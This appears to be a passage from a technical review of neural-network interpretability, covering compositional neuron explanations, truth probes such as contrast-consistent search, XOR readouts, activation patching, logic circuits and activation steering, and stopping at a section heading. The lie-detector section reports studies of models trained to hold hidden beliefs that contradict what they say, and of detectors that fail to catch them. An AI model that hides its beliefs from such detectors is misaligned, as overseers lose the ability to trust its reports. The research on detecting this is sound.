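Mu and Andreas studied ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained to classify images by scene, such as kitchens and swimming holes. Each neuron in the network produces a map with one activation per region of the image. Mu and Andreas enlarged this map to the size of the image and marked the pixels where the activation was in the neuron's top 0.5% across the dataset. The images came with pixel-by-pixel labels for 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours, so a formula such as "water and not blue" also marks a set of pixels.

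The score of a formula is its intersection over union (IoU) with the neuron. If $N$ is the set of pixels where the neuron is active and $L$ the set where the formula is true,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(N, L) = \frac{|N \cap L|}{|N \cup L|}$$

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, "water" covers 200, and they share 80. The union has 220 pixels, so "water" scores 80/220, or 0.36. If "water and not blue" covers 110 pixels and shares 75 with the neuron, it scores 75/135, or 0.56. The longer formula matches five fewer of the neuron's pixels but excludes 85 of the 120 water pixels where the neuron is inactive.

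Mu and Andreas used beam search to find a good formula. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, using "and", "or" and "not", and again keeps the ten best results. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length. For one neuron it returned "(water or river) and not blue".

### Findings in vision and language

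The average score of the best formula rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. One neuron that Network Dissection labels "bullring" turned out to respond to sports fields other than football fields, and its score rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged that 40 of the neurons (31%) responded to at least some unrelated things and the other 88 to a meaningful combination of concepts. For 50 of those 88, the words in the formula were related, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 responded to a shared visual property that the words don't express, and the remaining 10 responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

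The scores are low in absolute terms, so the formulas are at best partial descriptions of the neurons. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, ran the same search with three concepts per formula. On average, the formula covered 15% of the pixels where the neuron was highly active, and the neuron was highly active on 18% of the pixels that satisfied the formula.

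For language, Mu and Andreas used a recurrent network that classifies whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were the words and parts of speech in each sentence and the share of words the two sentences had in common. One neuron was active mainly when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". Other neurons responded to "nobody" in the second sentence or to high word overlap. These shortcuts often give the right answer without any understanding of the sentences.

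A high score doesn't mean that a neuron is useful. The image classifier was more accurate when well-explained neurons were active (a correlation of 0.31), but the language network was less accurate (−0.60). This is presumably because a neuron that a few words can describe is too simple for the language task.

### Longer formulas and chance

Raising the maximum length can't lower the best score, because shorter formulas remain available. Part of the increase from 0.059 to 0.099 is therefore automatic. Suppose a formula shares $I$ pixels with the neuron and their union has $U$ pixels. Adding a concept with "or" brings in $h$ further pixels where the neuron is active and $e$ where it isn't. The score rises exactly when

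$$\frac{I + h}{U + e} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{h}{e} > \frac{I}{U}$$

At a score of 0.06, adding a concept that contributes 7 hits and 100 misses raises the score. This standard is lenient, but the concept's hit rate is still about thirteen times chance, since the neuron is active on only 0.5% of all pixels. Chance matches are most likely with rare concepts, because a search over 1,105 concepts will find some that reach such a rate by luck in a handful of images. Searching on half of the images and scoring on the other half would expose these matches.

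Chance affects the score more when a neuron is often active. A formula that is always true gets a score equal to the share of inputs that activate the neuron. In the language network, the formula for one neuron scored 0.586. It requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second, which is true of nearly any pair of sentences. Mu and Andreas list the neuron as unclear, although its score is the highest among the language examples they discuss.

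La Rosa and colleagues found the same pattern in images when they looked beyond the strongest activations. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, and searched for a three-concept formula for each range. These are the results for ResNet-18:

| Activation range | Average IoU | Share with default labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
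| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

La Rosa and colleagues call formulas such as "black or blue or grey" default labels because the search also returned them for every range in untrained networks. These formulas have the highest scores but are the least informative, since they cover much of almost any photograph.

The comparison with an untrained network also partly addresses the objection about chance. If random activations lead to default labels, a formula about streets or bathrooms reflects something the trained network learned. But this supports only the formula's general subject, and its last concept could still be there by chance.

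More neurons also appear to respond to unrelated concepts when weaker activations are included. One neuron's formulas involved windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation ranges. In a manual check of 128 neurons, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations. Both figures depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as related. If they are roughly right, changing the threshold of an atom built on a single neuron can change what the atom means as well as how often it is true.

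### Searches that guarantee the best formula

Beam search can miss the best formula, because that formula may start from a concept the search discarded at the first step. Scoring every formula is impractical, because 1,198 concepts and three connectives ("and", "or", "and not") give about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. At 0.005 seconds each, that would take about two and a half years per neuron.

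In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) use upper bounds to avoid most of this work. For each partial formula, their program computes a score that no extension of it can exceed. It explores the most promising partial formulas first and discards any whose bound is below a score that another formula is certain to reach, so it can't discard the best formula.

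Suppose "sky" shares 20 pixels with the neuron that has 100 active pixels. Adding conditions with "and" or "and not" can only remove pixels from the region the formula covers, so the overlap can't exceed 20. The union always includes the neuron's own 100 pixels, so the score can't exceed 0.20. Since "water and not blue" already reaches 0.56, the program can skip every such extension of "sky". Extensions with "or" need a separate bound, based on the concepts that share the most pixels with the neuron.

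The bounds are tighter when few pixels have more than one label. The search took 0.08 seconds per neuron with 25 concepts that never overlap and 91 seconds with 847 such concepts. With 1,198 concepts that often overlap, it took 96 minutes, slightly less than the original beam search. A beam search that used part of the same calculation took two minutes.

A formula is "optimal" only in having the highest IoU on one set of images, for one activation range, among formulas that draw on a given list of concepts and stay within a maximum length. The formulas must also use each concept only once and be built by adding one concept at a time. "(Bed and pillow) or (sink and mirror)" can't be built that way, so the search would miss it even if it matched the neuron perfectly.

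La Rosa and Gilpin compared the results with those of beam search on three image classifiers, using the largest set of concepts. The scores in the last two columns are averages over the neurons for which the two searches returned different formulas.

| Network | Different formula | Of these, same score | Beam search IoU | Optimal IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 17% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
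| DenseNet | 39% | 27% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

La Rosa and Gilpin describe every beam-search formula that differs from the optimal one as non-optimal, even though some have the same score. Without these ties, the shares of non-optimal formulas are about 7%, 23% and 28%. The optimal formulas also raise the scores only slightly. The two researchers treat a neuron with a score below 0.04 as uninterpretable, and the DenseNet neurons in the table barely pass that threshold even with the best possible formula. Beam search was therefore a minor source of error, and a better search won't raise the scores much without other concepts or longer formulas.

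In one tie, beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", and the optimal search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit" for the same neuron. The formulas differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, and the dataset has no such image. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because the first implies an exception that nobody has observed. But the second implies that the neuron would respond to a ball pit in a dining room, which nobody has observed either, so only a new image could decide between them.

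### Concepts without labels

No search can return a concept that is missing from its list. Mu and Andreas give the example of a neuron whose formula is "cradle or autobus or fire escape". The images suggest that the neuron responds to vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label, rather than to three unrelated concepts. A program that used the formula would miss the rails of a staircase or a fence.

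In this case a person could infer the missing concept from the images, add labels for it and repeat the search. This is laborious because every image needs new labels. La Rosa and Gilpin allow for another model to produce the labels, which makes a larger vocabulary practical but adds that model's errors. Mu and Andreas point out that a failed search is weak evidence that a concept is absent from the network.

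*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating textual explanations of neurons, describes the method as applying primarily to convolutional neurons. This limit comes from the method's need for pixel-level labels. La Rosa and Gilpin leave transformers to future work.

### From a vision transformer to a logic program

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats them like tokens. It spreads information over many neurons and patches, so individual neurons are harder to describe. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, deal with this by training new neurons that suit a logic program. Their system, NeSyViT, replaces the model's last layer with 128 neurons whose outputs $z$ lie between 0 and 1. The training loss has three parts:

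$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The contrastive term favours similar outputs for images of the same class and different outputs for images of different classes. The entropy term averages $-z \log z - (1-z)\log(1-z)$, which is 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 0.06 for an output of 0.99, so minimizing it pushes outputs towards 0 or 1. The sparsity term keeps most outputs near 0.

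After training, the system rounds each output, which turns the neurons into predicates that are true or false of an image. A learning algorithm called FOLD-SE-M then finds rules with exceptions, in the style of "birds fly unless they are penguins". It first looks for a condition that covers many images of a class, then learns exceptions for the images that the condition wrongly includes. For bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, it produced three rules, here with their labels simplified:

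1. bed → bedroom
2. ¬kitchen equipment → bathroom
3. refrigerator → kitchen

The program applies the first rule whose condition is true and then stops, so the second rule means ¬bed ∧ ¬kitchen equipment → bathroom. In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain that the program runs from top to bottom, but their example rule classifies an image as a bathroom if it has no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. Applied alone, that rule would classify most bedrooms as bathrooms. Even with the rules in order, the program would classify a photograph of a beach as a bathroom, because it shows neither a bed nor kitchen equipment.

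The table compares the system with an ordinary vision transformer. "Size" is the total number of conditions in the rules.

| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with rules | Rules | Neurons used | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 99% | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 kinds of room | 98% | 99% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 kinds of room | 90% | 98% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 kinds of room | 76% | 94% | 10 | 12 | 14 |
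| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 43 | 44 | 51 |

Across the study's seven tasks, accuracy rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and the average size was 12. NeSyFOLD, an earlier system that extracts rules from convolutional networks, was 10 percentage points less accurate than the original networks and had an average size of 36.

The gain in accuracy probably comes from the new training loss, since rounding 128 outputs to yes or no can only discard information. Padalkar and Gupta don't report the accuracy of an ordinary classifier on the same 128 outputs, a comparison that would separate the effect of the rules from that of the training.

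In every row, the number of neurons used is close to the number of classes. This suggests that training produced roughly one neuron per class, and that the transformer has done most of the classification before the rules apply. "Bed → bedroom" may then mean little more than "the bedroom neuron is active, so this is a bedroom". Such a rule is short and accurate, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises a bedroom.

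The labels make this hard to notice. The system takes each neuron's ten most activating images and names the neuron after the objects that overlap most, by IoU, with the regions it responds to. In the three-room example, the "bed" neuron responded consistently to beds, but the other two responded to mixtures of things. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that such labels can mislead. They suggest that users inspect the image regions directly, which is feasible for three neurons but less so for 44.

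*NEUROLOGIC*, a newer framework, is also meant to extract rules directly from deep networks. According to its abstract, existing methods produce shallow rules that resemble decision trees and fail to express more abstract concepts. The three-room program fits that description.

### Overlap and causation

A neuron that is active on water may be responding to ripples, reflections or the rocks at the edge. IoU can't distinguish these if they occur together in the dataset, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof.

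Researchers can test a formula further by changing the input. La Rosa and colleagues hid everything except the pixels that satisfied the formula and compared the neuron's activations with those for the full image. The average similarity was 0.57 for three-concept formulas and 0.62 for single concepts, although the longer formulas had the higher IoU. But the comparison favours single concepts, because most of them were scenes that cover the whole image, so the masking changed little.

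Mu and Andreas used the formulas to predict mistakes. The neuron for water that isn't blue supports the class "swimming hole", so they coloured the water in a picture of one blue, and the prediction changed to "grotto". Several other networks made the same mistake, which suggests that they share a bias from the training data and makes the mistake weaker evidence about this particular neuron. Another neuron supports "clean room" but also responds to igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a corridor, ResNet-18 changed its answer to "clean room", but not all the other networks did, so this error seems to depend on something specific to ResNet-18.

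The language network failed in a similar way. Given "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", it correctly labeled "The ladies are cooking" as an entailment. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct label became "neither", but the network's output was "contradiction", as expected from the formula for the "nobody" neuron.

These are selected examples rather than a measured success rate. Changing the input also changes many neurons, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the neuron caused the new answer. Showing causation requires changing the neuron's activation while keeping the input fixed.

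## Whether the model itself follows the logic

ActivationReasoning deduces ¬fast outside the network, so its derivation would look the same whether the network guessed the answer, relied on a shortcut or made the same deduction itself. Showing that the network itself uses logic requires separate evidence about how its activations depend on one another.

To test whether a model itself follows the logic, researchers have checked whether the scores for related statements are consistent with each other, whether combinations of concepts can be read from the activations, and whether changing one concept changes the output as a formula predicts.

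### Contrast-consistent search

If a direction represents truth, a statement and its negation should get opposite scores. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses this requirement to train a truth probe without labels.

For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", a program writes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and records the model's activation for each. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first group and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the ending alone no longer separates them. A linear probe followed by the logistic function then gives $p^+$ and $p^-$, the probabilities that the two texts are true. For each question, the loss is

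$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The probe could meet that condition by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalizes this. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

A perfectly consistent probe has the same loss if "true" and "false" are swapped, so training can't determine which is which. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test questions. They also suggest using conjunctions to decide without labels. This could work because swapping true and false makes "and" behave like "or", while negation stays the same.

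Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for any general preference for one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model still reached 83.8%. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer that was missing from the output.

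### Negated statements

In 2024, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann reported that truth probes failed to generalise to negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures by a second direction next to the one for truth. Along the second direction, true statements score higher than false ones when they are affirmative, and lower when they are negated. A simplified example with invented scores shows the effect:

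| Statement | Truth direction | Second direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Italy | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on the first two statements can't tell the directions apart. If it uses their sum, it separates true from false perfectly for affirmative statements but not at all for negated ones. If the second direction is stronger, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. Training on both kinds of statement isolates the truth direction. Bürger and colleagues report that this direction also works for new topics, new types of statement and realistic lies. However, they showed only that truth takes up at least two dimensions, and other kinds of statement may reveal more.

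In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures to the models instead. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. In the two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the probes failed on every topic. They succeeded on four topics in the 13-billion versions and in Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. Simple and complex probes performed about equally well in the more capable models, which suggests the choice of probe isn't the main problem there.

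Success here means only an AUC above 0.5, which is better than random ranking, so the trend is more informative than the number of topics. A control suggests that the truth signal comes from training. On one topic, the four probes reached AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58 in a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, and 1.0 in the trained model.

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single statements and tested them on statements joined by "and" or "or". All the probes succeeded with Llama 3.1 8B, although disjunctions were harder on three topics. But an AUC measures only how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones of the same type, and a probe can pass this test without representing either connective. For example, a probe's score could simply count how many of the two parts are true. True conjunctions would then score 2 and false ones at most 1, while true disjunctions would score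 at least 1 and false ones 0. This score would rank each type perfectly, even though "A and B" would always get the same score as "A or B". A stricter test would use one threshold for all types of statement and check individual cases, such as whether "A and B" ever scores higher than A alone.

That comparison requires scores that work as degrees of belief. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that common probes don't produce such scores, because they learn a boundary between two groups. The paper also disputes the assumptions that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis and that a researcher's labels indicate what the model has learned. If the model has never encountered a fact, a probe trained on that fact's label picks up the researcher's choices rather than the model's beliefs.

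### Coherence without truth

A probe's answers can be consistent without being true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved this for CCS. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has a given property and 0 if it doesn't. Any yes-or-no property will do, such as having an even number of letters. Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text the probability $h$ and the "No" text $1 - h$. The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. In this example, the probe answers "Yes" whenever the number of letters is even, whatever the correct answer is.

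The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can compute every such property, or that training will find a probe that does. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained probes on activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. CCS predicted the sentiment of the reviews no better than guessing, but from many of its 50 random starting points it learned to identify the added word perfectly.

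A more realistic version inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A third experiment classified texts by topic, with a prompt that described Alice's general attitude but didn't give her answers. For texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her view. This is harder to fix than the banana problem, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the facts, and a language model needs to represent them to continue a story.

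Normalisation doesn't solve the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is their endings, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

Labels help, but probes trained with them showed similar problems in recent tests. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger (2026), collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same character prompt.

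*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tests four lie detectors, two of which read activations. When prompts led models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, the activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities were much less accurate. The fourth detector, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

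Inconsistent scores are good evidence that a probe doesn't measure truth, or that the model doesn't represent truth uniformly. Even if the scores are consistent, they don't show whose view of truth the probe has found, or that the model uses the scores. Bao and colleagues leave open whether the model uses them.

### XOR and linear readouts

The banana experiment raises a puzzle about what a linear probe can read. To get a low loss, the probe must give high scores to texts with "Banana" that end in "positive" and texts with "Shed" that end in "negative", and low scores to the other two kinds. This is the exclusive or (XOR) of "contains Shed" and "ends in positive", which is true when exactly one of them is true.

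If A and B are each 0 or 1, one threshold on their sum is enough for "and" or "or":

| A | B | A + B | A ∧ B: sum at least 1.5 | A ∨ B: sum at least 0.5 | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false | false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | false | true | true |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | false | true | true |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | true | true | false |

No threshold on the sum gives XOR, because the sum is 1 in the true cases and 0 or 2 in the false ones. Unequal weights don't help. With weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and a threshold $\tau$, the four rows require

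$$0 < \tau, \qquad w_A \ge \tau, \qquad w_B \ge \tau, \qquad w_A + w_B < \tau$$

The second and third conditions imply that $w_A + w_B$ is at least $2\tau$, which is greater than $\tau$ and contradicts the last.

A linear probe can detect "Bridge and San Francisco" from a separate direction for each concept, using its threshold to combine them, so its success is no evidence that the network has combined them. A linear probe that detects their XOR does give evidence that the network has processed them together, because some nonlinear step must have involved both concepts.

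*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) tests the claim that language models linearly represent the XOR of any two concepts they represent linearly, even when the combination has no obvious use. Marks expected to refute the claim, but linear probes could often read such XORs.

The explanation is disputed. If models store XORs because they use them, it is unclear how many they would store, since 20 concepts have about a million XORs of two or more. The XORs may instead be a by-product of other computations. Suppose a neuron responds to either A or B but can't exceed 1, so it outputs 1 when either or both are present. A linear probe can then compute XOR as twice the neuron's output minus A minus B. A neuron shared between concepts in superposition could make XOR readable in this way even if the network has no use for it. A commenter on Marks's post expects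 such dependence between features because it lets a network do more computation in the same number of layers.

The other explanation is that some XORs are useful. A comment on Marks's post points out that truth is an XOR in the CCS setup, because a text is true if the correct answer is "no" or the text ends in "Yes", but not both. Negation works the same way. The truth of "Paris is not in Italy" depends on whether Paris is in Italy and whether the sentence contains "not", and changing either one reverses the sentence's truth value. The second direction in Bürger's account is therefore an XOR of truth and negation.

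This suggests a general way for detectors to fail. Suppose every text used to train a bridge detector is in English. For those texts, "Bridge" and "Bridge XOR Spanish" are true in exactly the same cases, so the labels fit both equally well. A detector that relied on the XOR would work perfectly in English, but in Spanish it would miss every bridge and flag every text without one.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the XOR direction. If the bridge direction contributes scores of 1 and −1, and the XOR direction contributes $s$ and $-s$, a probe built from the difference between the two group averages gives bridges a score of $1 + s^2$ in English and $1 - s^2$ in Spanish. With $s = 0.2$, these are 1.04 and 0.96, so the error is harmless. With $s = 1$, the Spanish score is zero, as it was for the negated sentences about Paris. Adding Spanish texts to the training set solves this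 case, but nobody can vary every property that might matter. Von Klinski and colleagues also call for training data in which truth doesn't coincide with other concepts.

### Interchange interventions

An XOR that can be read from a model's activations still may not affect its output. To test whether it does, a researcher can run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. This is called an interchange intervention or activation patching. If a formula describes the model's computation, it should predict the new output.

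For the bridge rule, copying the city's part of the activation from a text about Sydney into the activation from a text about San Francisco should weaken the Golden Gate Bridge concept. That result would show that the concept depends on the city, but not that the network computes a conjunction, because the concept would also weaken if the network merely added up evidence for the bridge and the city.

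Telling these apart takes all four combinations. If $g(b, s)$ is the Golden Gate score with the bridge and San Francisco concepts set to 0 or 1, then

$$g(1,1) - g(1,0) - g(0,1) + g(0,0)$$

is 1 for "and", −1 for "or", −2 for XOR and 0 for simple addition. A nonlinear step between the concepts and the measurement would distort these values, so the best place to measure is the activation where the concepts first combine.

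Researchers often don't know which part of an activation represents a concept. Distributed alignment search starts from a proposed formula and learns a rotation of the activation space, so that swapping certain rotated coordinates changes the output as the formula predicts. Its score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps whose effect the formula predicts correctly. Since the search optimises for such correct predictions, the score means little unless the researcher computes it on new examples.

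A swap that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. It replaces an intermediate concept partway through a problem and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. When the concept is replaced in only one pass, later passes recompute information from the prompt and partly restore the original answer. A model can therefore depend on a concept even if replacing it in one pass has little effect on the final answer.

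### Circuits for propositional reasoning

The most detailed causal evidence comes from short logic problems, where researchers try to find the attention heads that carry out each step. An attention block has several heads, each with its own weights over earlier tokens. *A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) uses problems like this one: "A or B implies C, and D implies E. A is true, B is false and D is true. What is the truth value of C?"

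The models answer with a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, here A. If the question asks about E instead, the proof should begin with D. Hong and colleagues copied the activations of individual heads from the second version into the first and measured how far the output moved from A towards D. In Gemma 2 9B, they found four groups of heads:

1. Rule-locating heads find the rule about the letter in the question. One places over 85% of its attention on the rule's conclusion.
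2. Mover heads carry this information to the position where the answer begins.
3. Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant fact.
4. Decision heads attend to the letter that the model should write first.

The researchers then kept 13 heads at their original activations and set all the other heads to their activations for the question about E. This preserved 94% of the original difference between the scores for the two answers. When they also replaced the decision heads, the model favoured the wrong answer as strongly as if they had replaced every head. Without the fact-processing heads, 17% of the difference remained.

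This is good evidence that the model looks up the rule before it chooses a fact, but weaker evidence about how it handles the word "or". Changing the question mainly tests which rule the model looks up. Gemma 2 9B was tested only on the version with "or", where a model could succeed by finding one true fact and ignoring the word itself. The larger Gemma 2 27B handled both "and" and "or", and some of its heads attended to these words. Replacing those heads' activations with activations from a problem with the other connective strongly changed the output, which links the connective itself to the answer.

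*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven logical rules, including de Morgan's laws, in four models. A typical prompt gives facts (the values of A and B) and a formula (C is "not A or not B"), then asks for C. Replacing activations with averages showed that the facts mattered most in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late ones. This order was the same when the formula came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the layout of the prompt.

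The researchers also found attention heads that attend back to the truth values of the facts. In Qwen3 14B, averaging out the 64 strongest of these heads lowered the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while averaging out heads with no assigned role raised it by 0.04. The contrast between the two groups of heads was less clear in other models. Mistral 7B, for example, became much less accurate even when the researchers removed unrelated heads.

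Chen and colleagues analysed a pair of prompts only if the model answered both correctly. Such pairs made up about 75% of the total for the Qwen models when the facts came first, but only 35% to 40% for Llama and Mistral. Llama answered 64% of the original prompts correctly with the facts first, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the selected answers may have been correct by chance. The study also doesn't establish what the MLP blocks compute. The sequence of stages shows when the model uses each part of the problem, but not where it applies the truth table for "or".

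Longer deductions are closer to the forward chaining of ActivationReasoning. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied models that write out each step in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*. They changed single facts or rules in artificial problems to find the heads that select premises, match them with conditions and choose a rule. Setting about 3% of all heads to zero reduced the share of correct steps to nearly zero in all four models. One of them, Phi-4, fell to 44.6% accuracy on PrOntoQA but still produced text in the format of a proof.

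In Nguyen and colleagues' results, removing all these heads lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, substantially more than removing the same share of random heads, although they write in their introduction that general knowledge suffered only slightly. The heads are necessary for the deductions, but the model also uses them for other tasks, so the experiment hasn't isolated a module for logic.

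### Rules learned from examples

In all of these problems, the prompt states the rule. A model can also infer a rule from labelled examples, but then it is less clear whether it has represented a rule at all. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), a preliminary study from Brown University, gave Llama 3.1 objects such as a small blue triangle, each labelled according to a hidden rule like "blue or a circle". The model had to label a new object and then state the rule. The study argues that if one internal representation produces both answers, changing it should change both.

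For two rules, the researchers copied activations between runs. Copying at some places changed the label, but the stated rule never changed with it. They take this as strong evidence that the model uses separate representations for labelling and for explaining. The inference is shaky because, for one of the rules, the copies that changed the label were at the tokens that describe the new object. Copying activations there could change which object the model labels, and a model that followed its stated rule perfectly would then give a different label while stating the same rule.

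In another experiment, the researchers replaced the label the model had just produced with the opposite one, then asked for the rule. The stated rule changed about 90% of the time. This suggests that the model fits its explanation to the label, although a careful reasoner might also revise a rule after seeing a label that contradicts it. The tests used a small model that struggled to do both tasks at once, and the copying experiment had only one run per rule.

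The study's most direct test of logical structure concerns the rule "yellow XOR a circle". The researchers plan to use distributed alignment search to compare two formulas, one that treats XOR as a single operation and one that builds it from "and", "or" and "not". They have not yet reported results.

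## Steering a model with a logical conclusion

When forward chaining adds ¬fast to the list of true statements, the model's output does not change until a program acts on that conclusion. The simplest action is to stop the model or replace its output, as GAVEL can do, which requires only the conclusion. In conditional steering, the program applies a fixed change to the activations, such as one that makes refusal more likely, when a rule's conditions are met, so the operator needs one steering vector that works. ActivationReasoning steers the model towards the conclusion, for example to make it answer "true" or "France". This requires a vector for every conclusion the program might draw.

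### Additive steering

Most steering methods add a vector to the activation at one or more layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The steering vector $v$ is often the average activation for texts that show the desired behaviour minus the average for texts that don't. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The output barely changes if $\alpha$ is too low and becomes incoherent if it is too high.

A suitable strength for one model can be useless for another. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, scaled all their vectors to length one, but they still tested strengths from 1 to 8 on Llama models and from 10 to 80 on Qwen models. Helff and colleagues therefore tie the strength to the length of the activation. For a concept with a single SAE feature whose decoder direction is $d$, their formula is

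$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|_2\,\frac{d}{\|d\|_2}$$

At $\alpha = 0.4$, the added vector is 40% as long as the activation. If the two are perpendicular, steering turns the activation by about 22°. Helff and colleagues used a strength of 10 for ProverQA with Gemma, which under the same assumption turns the activation by 84°. The original activation then contributes only a tenth of the result's length, so steering nearly overwrites it.

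The formula also needs a decoder direction for the concept. When no SAE feature represents a derived concept, such as Golden Gate Bridge, the program has no single direction to steer towards. Helff and colleagues picked the directions for the verdicts "true", "false" and "uncertain" by hand, so the logic does not determine how a verdict steers the output.

### When a correct conclusion reaches the output

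Helff and colleagues varied the strength on PrOntoQA with Gemma 2 9B. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Steering strength | 1 hop | 3 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 33.8 |
| 0.3 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| 0.4 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.5 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 77.0 |
| 0.6 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 34.6 |

The detectors, rules and conclusions are the same in every row. The accuracy at 0.4 implies that the program reached the right verdict on most questions, so at 0.2 the model answered roughly 60% of the questions wrong despite a correct verdict. Weak steering was worse than none, since Gemma answers 48.5% of the one-hop questions correctly without steering.

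Helff and colleagues acknowledge that steering strength is the most sensitive setting, but they call the method stable at moderate settings. In the table, changing the strength by 0.1 in either direction lowers accuracy by 16 to 20 points. Their evidence for stability across layers is better. On Rail2Country with named colours, moving the SAE from layer 20 to layer 18 or 22 left accuracy at 93.7% and 93.3%, although they chose a strength for each layer separately.

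The best strength also depends on the task. For Gemma it was 0.4 on PrOntoQA, about 0.8 on Rail2Country and 10 on ProverQA, so a user with a new task would need labelled examples to find it. The scores in the table are all multiples of 0.05 points before rounding, which is consistent with Helff and colleagues having computed them on the test sets of 2,000 questions each. If they did, 93.5% is the best of five test results and is probably slightly too high.

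### Conditional activation steering

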